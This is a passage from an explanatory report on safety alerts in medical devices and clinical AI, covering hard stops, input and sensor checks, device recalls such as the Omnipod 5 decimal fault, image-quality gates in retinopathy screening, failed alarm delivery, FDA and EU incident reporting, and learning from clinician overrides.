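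Suppose 100 orders trigger an alert, of which 90 are mistakes and 10 are right for the patient. With a soft stop, clinicians cancel 30 of the mistakes. A hard stop prevents all 90 but also delays the 10 correct orders. It therefore prevents 60 more mistakes and causes 10 delays, which does more good than harm unless the average delay is more than six times as harmful as the average mistake. If the soft stop had already prevented 80 mistakes, the hard stop would prevent only 10 more, and would be worthwhile only if a delay did less harm than a mistake. Hospitals should therefore measure how well a soft stop works before replacing it.

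Few existing alerts are accurate enough to justify blocking an order. In Riyadh, the pharmacists thought physicians had been right to override 31 of the 37 drug-interaction alerts they examined. A hard stop would have held up all 31 orders. Even in the "new drug allergy" category, where physicians did worst, 16 of the 37 overrides were appropriate. Sepsis scores are an even weaker basis for a hard stop, because most of their alerts are false.

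A hard stop makes the most sense for an order that is almost never right and could cause severe, irreversible harm, when a safer alternative is immediately available. A dose ten times the maximum is a better candidate than a drug interaction that doctors can manage with monitoring. The block should also appear while the clinician is still choosing the treatment, because Penda found that clinicians are reluctant to reverse a plan they have already explained to the patient.

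Exceptions will still occur, so clinicians need a way to override a hard stop. In one intermediate design, physicians at Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan could override certain drug-interaction alerts by entering a password, as *Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* (Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues, 2015) describes. A password is quick and works at any hour, but people can learn to type it as automatically as they click a button. Approval from a pharmacist or senior doctor adds a second judgement, but it is safe only if someone with the authority to release the order can answer within minutes at night.

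In an emergency, the treating clinician should be able to override the alert at once and explain afterwards. The hospital should then review every override and how long each delay lasted. If clinicians override often and for good reasons, the rule is too broad, and the hospital should narrow it or go back to a soft stop.

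## Wrong inputs and warnings that do not arrive: recalls, safety notices and field studies

Hospital logs rarely show that the data behind an alert were wrong or that an alert never arrived, so the evidence on these failures comes mostly from recall notices, regulators' warnings and field studies. Much of it concerns ordinary software, loudspeakers and phone settings, which matter for AI devices because even a very accurate model needs correct input data and a working alarm.

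### Checks on typed numbers

Robinson's participants wanted devices to guard against their own entry mistakes. The simplest safeguard is a range limit, which rejects values outside set bounds. It catches a body temperature typed as 3.7°C instead of 37, but not a heart rate typed as 68 instead of 86, because both are normal. It also rejects correct values that are extreme, so someone with a glucose reading of 450 mg/dL gets no help from a dose calculator that accepts nothing above 400. Designers can reduce this problem by blocking only impossible values and asking users to confirm unlikely ones.

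Unit and decimal checks look for numbers that would make sense in another unit or with the decimal point moved. American glucose meters use mg/dL and British ones mmol/L, and 1 mmol/L equals about 18 mg/dL. A glucose entry of 6 is normal in mmol/L but impossible in mg/dL, so software can detect the mix-up. It should then prompt the user to specify the unit, which takes a few seconds, because converting the number without checking could introduce a new error. Misplaced decimal points in insulin doses are harder to detect because 0.5 units is an ordinary dose for a small child and 5 units is ordinary for an adult's meal. To catch these errors, the software needs information about the person.

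A device can compare each dose with the user's recent doses or with its own calculation, and ask for confirmation when the dose is far from either. This catches errors inside the range limit, provided the user reads the message. Someone who takes five doses a day and has to confirm every one will do so about 1,800 times a year, nearly always for a correct dose, and will probably stop reading. If only one dose in 50 needs the extra confirmation, the message appears about 37 times a year and is more likely to be noticed.

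### How 0.5 units becomes 5

The Omnipod 5 app controls an automated insulin delivery (AID) system and includes a calculator that suggests insulin doses for food or high glucose. The calculator uses arithmetic, and its fault did not involve a trained model. According to FDA's *Insulet Corporation Recalls Omnipod 5 Android App due to a Software Error*, when a user replaced the suggested dose with one below 1 unit and typed the decimal point first, the app did not register the point, so ".2" became 2 units and ".20" could become 20.

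Suppose a woman's glucose is 160 mg/dL, her target is 120, and each unit of insulin lowers her glucose by 50. The calculator suggests 0.8 units. She is about to go for a walk, so she types ".5" instead, expecting to end up at 135. The app reads this as 5 units, enough to lower her glucose by 250. She would have a severe low long before the insulin had finished working. If one unit covers 10 grams of carbohydrate, she would have to notice the mistake and eat 45 grams to offset the extra 4.5 units.

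The table compares some checks that an app could apply to her entry. The limits are illustrative.

| Check | ".5" read as 5 units | ".50" read as 50 units |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit of 10 units | Dose goes through | App blocks the dose |
| Warning if the dose is more than twice the suggestion | Warning appears | Warning appears |
| Routine confirmation screen | Dose goes through unless she notices | Dose goes through unless she notices |
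| Typing the dose twice | Dose goes through, because the app misreads both entries | Dose goes through, for the same reason |
| Adding the missing zero automatically | She gets 0.5 units | She gets 0.5 units |

A comparison with the suggested dose would have been a strong safeguard here, since 5 units is more than six times 0.8. It would also trigger warnings for some people who were right to take more, such as someone adding insulin for a dessert not entered in the calculator.

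According to Insulet's *Medical Device Correction* (2023), the company's notice to users, the app showed the dose the pump would actually give in the entry box, on the confirmation screen and again during delivery, when the user could still cancel. But a person who has just typed ".5" expects to see a 5, and can easily overlook the missing decimal point.

The FDA put the recall in its most serious class. It covered 28,919 devices in the United States, with two reported injuries and no reported deaths. Insulet first told users to type a zero before the decimal point and check the dose on each screen. It released a corrected app on 7 December 2023, and the old version stopped working after 20 December. The fault did not affect the separate controllers that Insulet supplied to American users.

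RecallCheck, a website that reproduces recall entries, lists another Insulet app, with about 80,000 active users, that could read 0.1 units as 1. A tester can find this kind of fault before release by typing small doses in every way a user might and comparing each with the dose on the screen.

### Checks on sensor readings

A sensor plausibility check compares a new reading with earlier ones, with another sensor or with what the body can do. If glucose appears to drop from 140 to 50 mg/dL in five minutes, that is 18 mg/dL a minute, far faster than usual, and the device can hold back the reading and wait for the next. This helps with sudden errors, such as those caused by lying on a sensor, but it leaves a gap in the data during which the wearer gets no low alarm, even if the drop is real.

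A steady error is harder to detect because each reading agrees with the one before. In November 2025 Abbott told users to stop wearing certain FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors that could give low readings over a long period. FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* warns that wearers could respond by eating too much carbohydrate or by skipping or delaying insulin. By 7 January 2026, Abbott had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the problem. An earlier HealthDay article, *Millions of Abbott Glucose Sensors Recalled After Faulty Readings Linked to Deaths*, put the number of affected sensors at about 3 million. The injury count was then just over 700, and Abbott said that about 60 of those injuries and none of the deaths occurred in the United States. Some of the people in these reports may have been harmed for other reasons.

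A sensor that reads too low causes false low alerts and missed high alerts. Suppose it reads 60 mg/dL below the true level. A wearer at 120 sees 60 and gets a low alarm, while a wearer at 280 sees 220 and gets no high alert if the limit is 240. An AID algorithm using the same readings will hold back insulin that the wearer needs.

Catching this error takes an independent measurement. The FDA repeats Abbott's advice to use a blood glucose meter when readings do not match symptoms or expectations, but someone with moderately high glucose may feel nothing unusual. The calibration finger-pricks in early AID systems drove many people to give the systems up, but they also gave the device a second measurement to compare with its own. An occasional finger-prick, perhaps soon after fitting each new sensor, would restore some of that protection with less work, though a check at that point would miss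 a fault that began later.

### Image-quality gates

Software that analyzes medical images often has a quality gate, which rejects images too blurred or dark to interpret. This prevents the software from giving a confident answer based on an image too poor to show the disease, but someone then has to retake the image or examine the patient another way.

The best-known field study of this problem is *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020). Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics in Thailand who used a Google system to look for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Thailand had about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million people with diabetes, MIT Technology Review reports in *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Nurses had been sending photographs to a specialist elsewhere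 and waiting up to ten weeks for an answer, which the AI could in principle give in less than ten minutes.

The developers had trained the model on high-quality scans and set it to reject poor ones. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Staff told patients whose images were rejected to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who had no car or could not easily miss work. Nurses were frustrated when they thought a rejected image showed a healthy eye, and they sometimes lost time retaking or editing it. Slow internet added to the delays, and one nurse said her clinic had screened only ten patients in two hours.

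An invented example shows when a strict gate is worth this trouble. Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people and the software rejects the images of 200, of whom 20 have disease that needs a specialist. If the software had read those images anyway, it would have detected disease in 12 of the 20. With the gate, the clinic refers all 200. If everyone attends, specialists find the other 8 people with disease as well, but 180 people without it also make the trip.

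But patients may take "we could not read your photograph" less seriously than "you may have eye disease". If they attend less than 60% as often after the first message as after the second, screening finds fewer people with disease with the gate than without it, because 12 is 60% of 20. Attendance can be very low even when the software finds disease. Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, followed up 64 patients referred from a health centre in Punjab, India. Of the 28 they reached by phone, only nine had seen an ophthalmologist. The most common reason for not going was the harvest.

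The Thai team improved the study's rules for rejected images by having eye specialists review the image and the patient's records before anyone made a referral (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). This takes up specialists' time, which the software was meant to save, but looking at a photograph is much quicker than an appointment.

Later evidence suggests that many rejections are avoidable. Tran, Estevez and colleagues (2025), in *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence for Diabetic Retinopathy*, reviewed 18 studies. In one, a later trial of screening in Thailand, the software judged more images ungradable than specialists did, and the specialists who re-read its referrals agreed with 387 of 602 (64%). In an American study, staff at primary care sites, most of them new to eye photography, got usable images 90% of the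 time at the first attempt and 97% of the time when they could use drops to widen the pupil. But even in a Taiwanese hospital where a trained technician took every photograph in a dark room, only 69% were good enough to analyse.

Pupil-widening drops take time to work and blur vision for hours, so giving them to every patient would be wasteful. *Risk factors for nondiagnostic imaging in a real-world deployment of artificial intelligence* (2024) used records from Johns Hopkins Medicine to identify patients who were likely to get no result. Staff could give those patients the drops before the first photograph and spare them a failed attempt.

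A gate can also be too lenient. In the Punjab study, human graders judged 50 of 686 eyes ungradable, but the software rejected only four. It therefore gave results for 46 eyes that the graders had judged ungradable. Of the 50 eyes, 21 had cataracts, which cloud the lens. A nurse can retake a blurred photograph, but retaking it will not help much if the lens is cloudy, so a rejection message should give the reason.

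Published accuracy figures often leave out patients whose photographs cannot be graded. Brant, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, checked a sample of patients screened with a Google system at 45 sites. The system found 97% of severe retinopathy cases among patients with gradable photographs, but human graders could not assess the photographs of 596 of the 4,537 patients (13%). *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment*, a meta-analysis, cites an earlier review in which about 31 studies excluded ungradable images from their results. A clinic that plans its staffing from such studies will underestimate how many patients need to be photographed again.

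### Refusing to score an unfamiliar patient

A sharp image can still come from a patient unlike anyone in the training data. Software can avoid a meaningless prediction by refusing to score such a patient, as COMPOSER does for sepsis. This mainly burdens people who were poorly represented in the training data, because the software will refuse them most often. If they belong to a group that already has poor access to care, each refusal adds to their disadvantage.

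Simple entry rules can exclude patients in the same way. *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data* compared two eye-screening systems, IDx-DR and RetCAD. IDx-DR requires two images of each eye, which is a problem for patients with only one eye. RetCAD accepts one to eight images per eye and can analyse a single eye. Missing images prevented an analysis for 7.8% of patients with IDx-DR and 5.7% with RetCAD. Some of these refusals came from the form's design, and a better design could avoid them without making the model less safe.

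Clinicians and developers disagree about whether a user should be able to override such a refusal. Either way, the refusal needs a next step, such as a specialist's review or an ordinary examination. Otherwise, busy staff may treat "no result" as "nothing wrong".

### Alerts that do not reach the user

On 5 February 2025, the FDA warned people with diabetes that their phones might not deliver alerts from glucose monitors, insulin pumps and automated insulin delivery systems. It had received reports from users who did not get or hear an alert. In some cases, according to the agency's press release, the users thought they had set up the alerts, and the missed alerts "may have contributed" to serious harm, including death.

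The FDA identified three kinds of cause. The first was settings, such as a missing notification permission, a "do not disturb" mode, or a "deep sleep" mode that the app enters after a period without use. The second was new accessories, such as wireless earphones or a car's audio system, which can change the volume or stop the sound. The third was an update to the phone's operating system that the medical app did not yet support.

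The agency advised users to:

- turn off automatic operating-system updates, and check the device maker's website before installing one
- confirm the alert settings after an update or a new accessory, then watch the app closely to make sure alerts still arrive
- check volume, vibration and notification settings at least once a month
- call the device maker's technical support if alerts fail.

This advice is sensible but has drawbacks. Operating-system updates often fix security faults, so a user who postpones one to protect the alarms leaves the phone exposed for longer. And if a setting changes at a random time between monthly checks, the alarm will be off for about 15 days on average before the next check.

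Dedicated receivers avoid the problems with phone settings but can fail in other ways. In 2025 Dexcom recalled some receivers for its glucose monitors because the speaker could fail. An FDA database entry gives the cause as defective foam or an assembly error, which could make the speaker lose contact with the circuit board. FDA's *Continuous Glucose Monitor Receiver Recall* lists at least 56 reported injuries and no reported deaths. Dexcom (2025) had confirmed 112 complaints about the fault worldwide by May, and told customers that the receivers would still vibrate and show the alert on the screen. The vibration and on-screen alert may not wake someone who has left the receiver on a bedside table.

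Dexcom said the fault had been reported in 0.015% of affected receivers, according to MedTech Dive. The true rate may be higher, because people discover a silent speaker only if they test it or notice a missed alert. The company's phone users, who are the majority, did not have this fault.

### Backups and what they miss

When no alert arrives, the user cannot tell whether the patient is well or the alert has failed. A signal-loss alert removes some of this ambiguity by sounding when readings stop arriving. The receiver or phone has to produce it, because a disconnected glucose sensor cannot send a message. If the alert sounds after four missed readings at five-minute intervals, glucose falling at 2 mg/dL a minute will have dropped by 40 mg/dL in those 20 minutes.

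No single backup covers every fault.

| | Phone on silent | Broken speaker | Lost connection | Sensor reads too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-loss alert | No help if the phone silences it too | No help | Works | No help |
| Second device with its own alarm | Works | Works | Works if it has its own link to the sensor | No help |
| Regular alarm test | Works until a setting changes | Works until the speaker fails | No help | No help |
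| Alert that the user cannot silence | Works if the phone allows it | No help | No help | Adds false alarms |
| Finger-prick test | No help unless the user thinks to test | No help unless the user thinks to test | Replaces the missing reading | Works |

A second device is useful as a backup only if it fails for different reasons. If a phone and a separate receiver each miss 1% of alerts, and the causes are unrelated, both will miss the same alert one time in 10,000. But if one faulty sensor supplies both devices, they will show the same wrong number. A watch that goes silent whenever its paired phone does is also a poor backup. An independent backup also adds to the alarm noise that already annoys many AID users.

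A regular test finds faults that nobody would otherwise notice. Dexcom asked users to test the speaker every time they charged the receiver, but cautioned that a speaker that passed could still fail without warning. Manufacturers could automate the test by having devices with a microphone play a short tone and check that the microphone picks it up. A hospital can similarly test a sepsis alert with a dummy patient whose record should trigger it at a set time each day.

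Alerts that users cannot silence, such as the urgent low alarm on the FreeStyle Libre 3, protect people who have forgotten their settings. This design suits an emergency in which a few minutes matter and the user may be asleep. But if the sensor reads too low, the alarm could wake a family night after night for no reason, and they might remove the sensor or switch off the phone. An alarm that cannot be turned off therefore needs a more accurate sensor than one that can.

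### Who should do the checking

The FDA asks users to check their phones every month. It is also working with manufacturers so that they evaluate phone settings before patients use a device and keep testing them afterwards. Manufacturers can do many of these checks better than users can. A company can test a new operating system once for all its users, who might otherwise discover a problem only by missing an alarm. An app can often read the phone's settings, so it could warn the user at bedtime that low alarms will not sound.

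Relying on users to notice errors is also risky when many people have to do it many times. If 10,000 Omnipod users had each typed a dose without the leading zero once a week and noticed the wrong number 99.9% of the time, ten people a week would still have received at least ten times the insulin they wanted. The software update removed the fault, so users no longer had to catch it themselves.

Some checks can be done only by the user, because a manufacturer cannot know that a parent sleeps too deeply to hear the phone, that the earphones are in another room, or that a wearer with a reading of 50 feels well. The people who most need the alarm, such as small children, people confused by low glucose and older people who find phone settings difficult, may also be the least able to check it. A clinic could test the alarm for them when it sets up the device, using the phone and accessories they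 will use at home.

Manufacturers can also create work for users when they force an update. Insulet disabled the old Omnipod app, which stopped anyone from using its faulty calculator. But the update needed a phone with more than 15% battery and, where mobile service was poor, possibly a Wi-Fi connection. A user who missed the notices and found the app blocked just before a meal had to install the update before taking insulin. Insulet gave two weeks' notice, which made this less likely. A manufacturer planning a forced update could also keep basic controls for giving insulin and stopping the pump available until the new version is running.

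## How problems are reported and what the reports show

The faults behind recalls and safety notices came to light because somebody reported them to a manufacturer or regulator. If an insulin pump's low-glucose alarm fails in the United States and the wearer tells the manufacturer, the company must decide whether to notify the FDA. It must report deaths, serious injuries, and any malfunction likely to cause either if it happened again (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025, *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*). It usually has 30 days to report, or five if it must act to prevent substantial harm to the public.

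A nurse whose alert fails is likely to report it on the hospital's own incident form. An American hospital must report a death or serious injury to which a device may have contributed, but it need not report a malfunction that causes no such harm. If a doctor spots the problem in time and the patient recovers, people outside the hospital may never hear of it. The nurse, or the person wearing the device, can also report directly to the FDA through MedWatch, its voluntary reporting programme.

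Manufacturers in the European Union have less time to report problems. Shojaei, Yakar and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD*, list deadlines of 2 days for a serious threat to public health, 10 days for a death or an unexpected serious decline in a patient's health, and 15 days for other serious incidents. Manufacturers must also report a significant rise in less serious incidents, which could reveal a fault before it hurts anyone. The EU's AI Act also requires hospitals to report serious incidents to the manufacturer and the authorities, but the EU has postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems until at least December 2027.

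In Great Britain, manufacturers must report serious incidents to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency. Patients and clinicians may report problems through the agency's Yellow Card scheme.

Most research on AI device incidents uses MAUDE, the FDA's public database of device reports. In March 2026 the FDA launched a replacement, the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), and planned to move device reports into it in May. In October, UA.News' *55% of US summary medical device reports filed late* still described the change as under way. The FDA says AEMS will publish reports in real time instead of quarterly. According to Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), AEMS also gives access to device reports back to 1986, while MAUDE covers only the last decade.

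These changes make reports easier to find but do not require anyone to submit more. Mintz's *FDA in Flux* (2026) notes that the reporting process has not changed and that publishing voluntary reports without first reviewing them could create misleading patterns.

### What went wrong in the reported cases

The 2026 review *From model failure to system harm* cites an early study of 266 reports made to the FDA between 2015 and October 2021 about 25 devices that used machine learning. Problems with the data going into the device accounted for 218 reports (82%), algorithm errors for 25, and problems with how the device was used for 18.

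In 203 of the 218 reports behind the 82%, the device captured no data at all, mostly because of mechanical faults and other breakdowns. Only 15 concerned wrong or contaminated data, such as images with a portion cut off, so the 82% is not evidence that bad data are the main hazard of medical AI. One model of mammography machine accounted for 184 of the full set of 266 reports. Without it, algorithm errors could make up as much as 30% of the remaining reports, compared with 9% of the full set.

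Someone was harmed in 10 of the 18 use problems (56%) and in 33 of the 248 device problems (13%), so use problems were about four times as likely to involve harm. Part of this difference may come from the reporting rules. A manufacturer must report a dangerous malfunction even if nobody was hurt, but it may hear about a user's mistake only if someone was hurt.

Manufacturers also wrote 241 of the 266 reports, so they usually decided whether to blame the device or the user. In five cases, a consumer heart monitor showed a normal rhythm when the user was having a heart attack. The monitor could detect irregular rhythms but not heart attacks, and the manufacturer attributed all five cases to use error. One of the five users said they had delayed seeking emergency care because of the result. A manufacturer could also blame users for overlooking a misread decimal point like the one in the Omnipod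 app.

Three later studies examined more devices: *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), and Babic's study. Their totals cannot be added because the studies used overlapping lists of devices and the same FDA database.

| Study | Devices | Reports | Harm or recalls |
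|---|---|---|---|
| Early study | 25, all with reports | 266 | 43 reports described harm |
| Babic and colleagues | 823 | 943 | 84 reports coded as injuries and 2 as deaths |
| *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* | 691, of which 36 had reports | 489 | 30 injuries and 1 death |
| Ren and colleagues | 903, of which 52 had reports | Not counted | 43 devices recalled |

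The codes for injury and death can miss harm or overstate a device's role in it. In the early study, at least 15 reports that described harm were coded as malfunctions. Both deaths in Babic's sample involved people who used a glucose meter, but neither report linked the death to the device.

Ren's team found that manufacturers had recalled 12 of the 31 devices with a reported use problem, compared with 31 of the other 872. After adjustment, use problems were associated with a recall rate about 3.3 times as high, though the 95% credible interval (0.97 to 10.71) includes the possibility of no difference. The team also counted European safety notices, which manufacturers issue when they correct a device, so a link between those notices and recalls is unsurprising. Of the 43 recalled devices, 22 had no matching report or notice in either source, so someone watching only those sources would have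 had no warning.

### Why a few products dominate

Two products accounted for 594 of the 943 reports in Babic's sample, or 63%. A laboratory system that identifies microorganisms had 319 reports, mostly of misidentifications, and DarioHealth's glucose meter, which works with a phone app, had 275. The article also says that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of reports, which does not fit its breakdown by product type.

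The early study excluded glucose meters because its researchers found no evidence that the meters used machine learning. It also excluded CGMs that only supplied readings to separate AI software. Much of any total therefore depends on what researchers count as an AI device.

A product may collect many reports because it is dangerous, because many people use it, or because its manufacturer is careful about reporting. In a hypothetical example, device A has 100 reports from 10 million uses, and device B has 5 reports from 10,000 uses. Although device A has 20 times as many reports, device B has 50 times as many per use. If device B's manufacturer also reports a smaller share of its problems, the difference in actual problems per use is even larger.

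MAUDE, the US database of medical device reports, does not record how many times a device is used, so researchers cannot use it to calculate the rate of problems per use. European rules partly address this. Shojaei and colleagues explain that manufacturers must prepare periodic safety reports that include estimates of how many patients use a device and how often.

A small number of reports can point to a serious problem. Babic's sample included only two reports about the WAVE Clinical Platform, a remote monitoring system. Both said it had failed to send emergency alerts to the intended recipients.

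### What the databases miss

The FDA's database contains little about sepsis alerts. Researchers search it for FDA-authorised devices, and TREWS received clearance only in May 2026. Researchers found problems with Epic's sepsis model by examining hospital records, and a search for authorised AI devices would have missed them.

Even when a device is in the database, nobody may realise that it contributed to an injury. If a sepsis score stays low and the doctor starts treatment late, the case looks like an ordinary missed diagnosis. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases* lists this failure to recognise a device's role as one reason for under-reporting, along with staff not knowing how to report and working in places where reporting is uncommon.

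Attribution can also go wrong in the other direction. Babic's team describes a heart scan analysis that gave a patient a negative result, which a later scan showed to be wrong. The manufacturer reported an injury, then concluded that one of its analysts, not the software, had made the mistake.

Some faults can't be detected from a single case. If a model gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease and the patient turns out not to have it, the model may still be right, because one in five patients with that score should be without the disease. But if it gives 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, it is badly calibrated. Incident reports describe one event at a time, so they are poorly suited to finding this kind of fault. Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers also send regulators quarterly updates on changes to a model's training data, the conditions in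 which people use it, and its performance.

A report without the software version is hard to use, because an update may have introduced the fault or already fixed it. *From model failure to system harm* cites an analysis in which 44.9% of FDA-approved radiology AI devices had received version updates. Reports often lack basic facts too. None of Babic's 943 reports included the location of the event, and 32% had no date, compared with 22% of reports on devices in general.

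Researchers also have trouble finding the right reports. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* reports that the standard naming systems for medical devices have no codes specific to AI, so its researchers had to screen many records by hand. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* found only 215 reports under software product codes between 2015 and 2019, out of 5.1 million for all devices.

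Manufacturers can also combine many events in a single summary report. HealthDay's *Medical Device Adverse Event Reports Often Incomplete, Inaccurate* (2026) describes a study of 6,308 such reports on all kinds of devices. More than half missed the FDA's 30-day deadline, and 57% identified no problem with the device or its use. Some listed one event when they contained several, so totals based on the listed numbers leave out 11,902 events.

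A correct alert that staff ignored is especially unlikely to be reported. The device worked, so the manufacturer has no malfunction to report, and the clinician would have to report their own mistake. Babic and colleagues make a similar point about tools that doctors find useless and stop consulting, because poor usability is not normally reportable. A hospital could find ignored alerts without relying on reports, for example by listing each sepsis alert that staff dismissed in a patient who was later diagnosed with sepsis. Reviewers could then check whether the alert had given staff a real chance to act sooner.

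### Reporting channels closer to the patient

A report button in the device lets users describe a problem while they still remember it. The software can automatically add the time, version, input data and alert settings to the report. The button must be easy to find even when no alert is on the screen, because users also need to report alerts that should have appeared but didn't.

If nurses reported every false alert, the hospital would receive too many reports to investigate each one properly. COMPOSER produced about 235 alerts a month, so if four in five were false, there would be about 188 reports a month. Staff could instead count the routine reports and watch for a rise, and individually investigate any report of harm or a missing alert.

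A live support line is better for wearers when they need help at once, as Robinson's participants wanted. It also lets the manufacturer ask questions before the details are lost. In one DarioHealth report, the company tried several times to reach a user and got no answer. In another, the user refused to troubleshoot. Once the wearer is safe, asking for the device version and the time of the event during the first call would avoid some of these gaps.

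Hospitals can use their incident systems to examine problems that the law does not require anyone to report. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026) proposes adapting the meetings at which clinicians review deaths and complications. Reviewers would reconstruct how an AI error passed through the work of a clinic or ward, and would include near misses and cases where the AI's role was "uncertain but plausible". Under that standard, a hospital could discuss a late sepsis diagnosis without first proving that the AI's score caused the delay.

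Reviewers need to know what the software displayed at the time. Shojaei and colleagues recommend recording the output, the model version, the user's response and any override. The AI Act requires hospitals and manufacturers to keep logs for at least six months, but a cancer that software missed may take longer to discover. Hospitals would do better to keep logs for as long as it usually takes to discover the errors they are looking for.

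The same article suggests that radiologists record whether they overrode the AI and give a brief reason. This takes little time, but it can only reveal errors in cases that somebody reviews. In the article's example, software clears prostate scans when it is confident that they show no significant cancer, and no radiologist has to read them. The article therefore also suggests checking a random sample of the cleared scans. If the software clears 2,000 scans and misses a cancer in 1 in 100 of them, radiologists who check 5% should expect to find one cancer and leave 19 undiscovered. The sample can help estimate the error rate, but it will not protect most of the affected patients.

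Regulators may rely more on this kind of checking in future. The September issue of Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026) reports that the FDA is considering accepting more uncertainty before it authorises generative AI devices, in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. That monitoring could include having clinicians review a sample of outputs.

### Using overrides to improve the model

Singh and colleagues want to use overrides to retrain the AI. They distinguish five reasons for an override, each of which should lead to a different response:

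- The clinician knows something about the patient that is not in the record, so the model needs more information.
- The clinician has the same information but disagrees, which is direct evidence about the recommendation.
- The clinician agrees but lacks time or staff, so the model should not learn from the override.
- A local protocol takes priority, and the software should allow for it.
- The clinician lacks the skill or confidence to follow the advice, and needs support.

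Confusing the different reasons doctors reject a recommendation could make a good model worse. In one example, 35 of 50 doctors reject a sound drug recommendation because they are unsure how to start the treatment. Software that treated every rejection as disagreement would stop recommending the drug.

Their solution is to give more weight to clinicians with more skill in the relevant area. Let *d* be how much better the clinician's choice is than the AI's, and let *β* rise with the clinician's skill. In their model, the odds that the clinician prefers their own choice are *e* raised to the power *β* × *d*, where *e* is about 2.718. Suppose *d* is 1, and *β* is 3 for an expert and 0.5 for a novice. The odds are then about 20 to 1 for the expert and 1.6 to 1 for the novice. If the AI's choice is better by the same amount, *d* is −1 and the odds reverse. The expert's override is therefore about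 20 times as likely when it is right as when it is wrong, compared with only 1.6 times for the novice's.

However, an expert can also override an alert out of haste, habit or error. A highly skilled consultant may dismiss her fortieth warning of the day without reading it. Clinicians do not record which of the five reasons applies to each override, so the software has to infer the reason from patterns, and a habit can look like a consistent opinion. A system trained on the Riyadh physicians' mistaken overrides of drug-allergy alerts might learn to send fewer of those alerts.

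Singh's team would also use what later happened to the patient, such as blood pressure after 30 days. This works better for long-term conditions than for sepsis, where treatment may change the outcome within hours. Their formula also includes the clinic's payment contract, so the recommended treatment for the same patient could depend on how the clinic is paid. The team has not yet reported tests of the method's predictions. Until it does, it would be safer to use overrides to choose cases for expert review, and to change the model only after reviewers have judged whether each override was right.

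### What people expect after an incident

Patients may not suspect a device that their health service has endorsed. Sujan, White and colleagues (2022), in *Stakeholder perceptions of the safety and assurance of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, interviewed four intensive-care patients, 13 hospital staff, five technology developers and four regulators in 2019. The interviews covered an AI infusion pump that could adjust a patient's insulin by itself, and how to manage incidents involving such devices. One patient said many people think of new technology as "okay, we can trust that, the NHS have said it". People who think this way may blame their illness or themselves when something goes wrong, so a hospital should tell patients when a device acts by itself and what a fault might look like.

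Sujan and colleagues conclude that safety work should cover the whole system of care, not only the technology. After an insulin overdose, for example, investigators would ask whether the algorithm was wrong, but also who set the pump's limits, how many patients the nurse had and whether anyone could hear the alarm.

The public may expect regulators to lead the response to harm from medical AI. *Cautious optimism* (Townsend, Hodge and colleagues, 2025) reports concerns about medical AI from 20 people in the United Kingdom, 17 of whom identified with at least one minority or marginalised group. They saw responsibility for dealing with harm as shared but placed it mainly with regulators. But regulators depend heavily on manufacturers to report problems to them. Participants also worried about discrimination and loss of autonomy, which a form designed to record deaths, injuries and malfunctions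 may not capture. Some worried that language, disability or limited technical skill would exclude people, so a reporting channel should offer a phone call and an interpreter as well as a button in an app.

Clinicians have asked for answers as well as a way to report problems. TREWS users valued being able to question its developers, and emergency physicians at Duke wanted to hear about cases they had missed. A hospital or manufacturer could meet both requests by telling each person who reports a problem what the investigation found and whether anything changed. Without a reply, someone who reports an alarm that failed to sound has little reason to report the next failure.

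## Labels and legal requirements: what users are told and whether it helps

A manufacturer that learns of a fault can change the device, add a safeguard or tell users about the problem. Under ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, and the European Union's Medical Device Regulation (MDR), manufacturers should start with safe design, add protective measures where a risk remains, and turn to information for users last. They can use all three, but they should not rely on a warning for a hazard that they could have removed through design.

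The decimal-point fault in the Omnipod 5 app shows the difference between three kinds of risk control. Making the app register the point is safe design. Warning users when a dose is far above the suggested one is a protective measure, and Insulet's advice to type a zero before the point was information. The advice came first because a company can send a notice faster than it can test new software, but the hazard ended only when the corrected app replaced the old one.

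The MDR counts alarms as protective measures, so an alert belongs to the second level of risk control and its explanation in the manual to the third.

### Why a manual cannot repair a poor alert

A written warning protects only users who read it, remember it when the hazard arises and can act on it, whereas a design change protects everyone who has the new version. If 80% of users read the warning, 70% of those remember it in time, and 90% of those act correctly, the warning protects about half of all users.

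If a hospital's alert threshold is too low, nurses can learn from the manual that most alerts are false but not which ones, so they still have to check every patient or guess. A missing input check is even harder to make up for with a written warning, because someone who has mistyped a dose usually believes it is correct.

Information is the right remedy when the user knows something the device does not detect. Only the wearer can tell that a low reading does not match how she feels, so the manufacturer has to tell her to do a finger-prick test in that case. Information also helps when a stronger safeguard would itself cause harm. For example, a hard stop can delay an order that the patient needs.

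### What the FDA asks for

American law requires a medical device's labelling to give adequate directions for use. If a device is sold without a prescription, the directions must be good enough for a layperson to use it safely. For a prescription device, the manufacturer must give clinicians the information they need, including hazards, contraindications and precautions. These duties apply whether or not the device uses AI.

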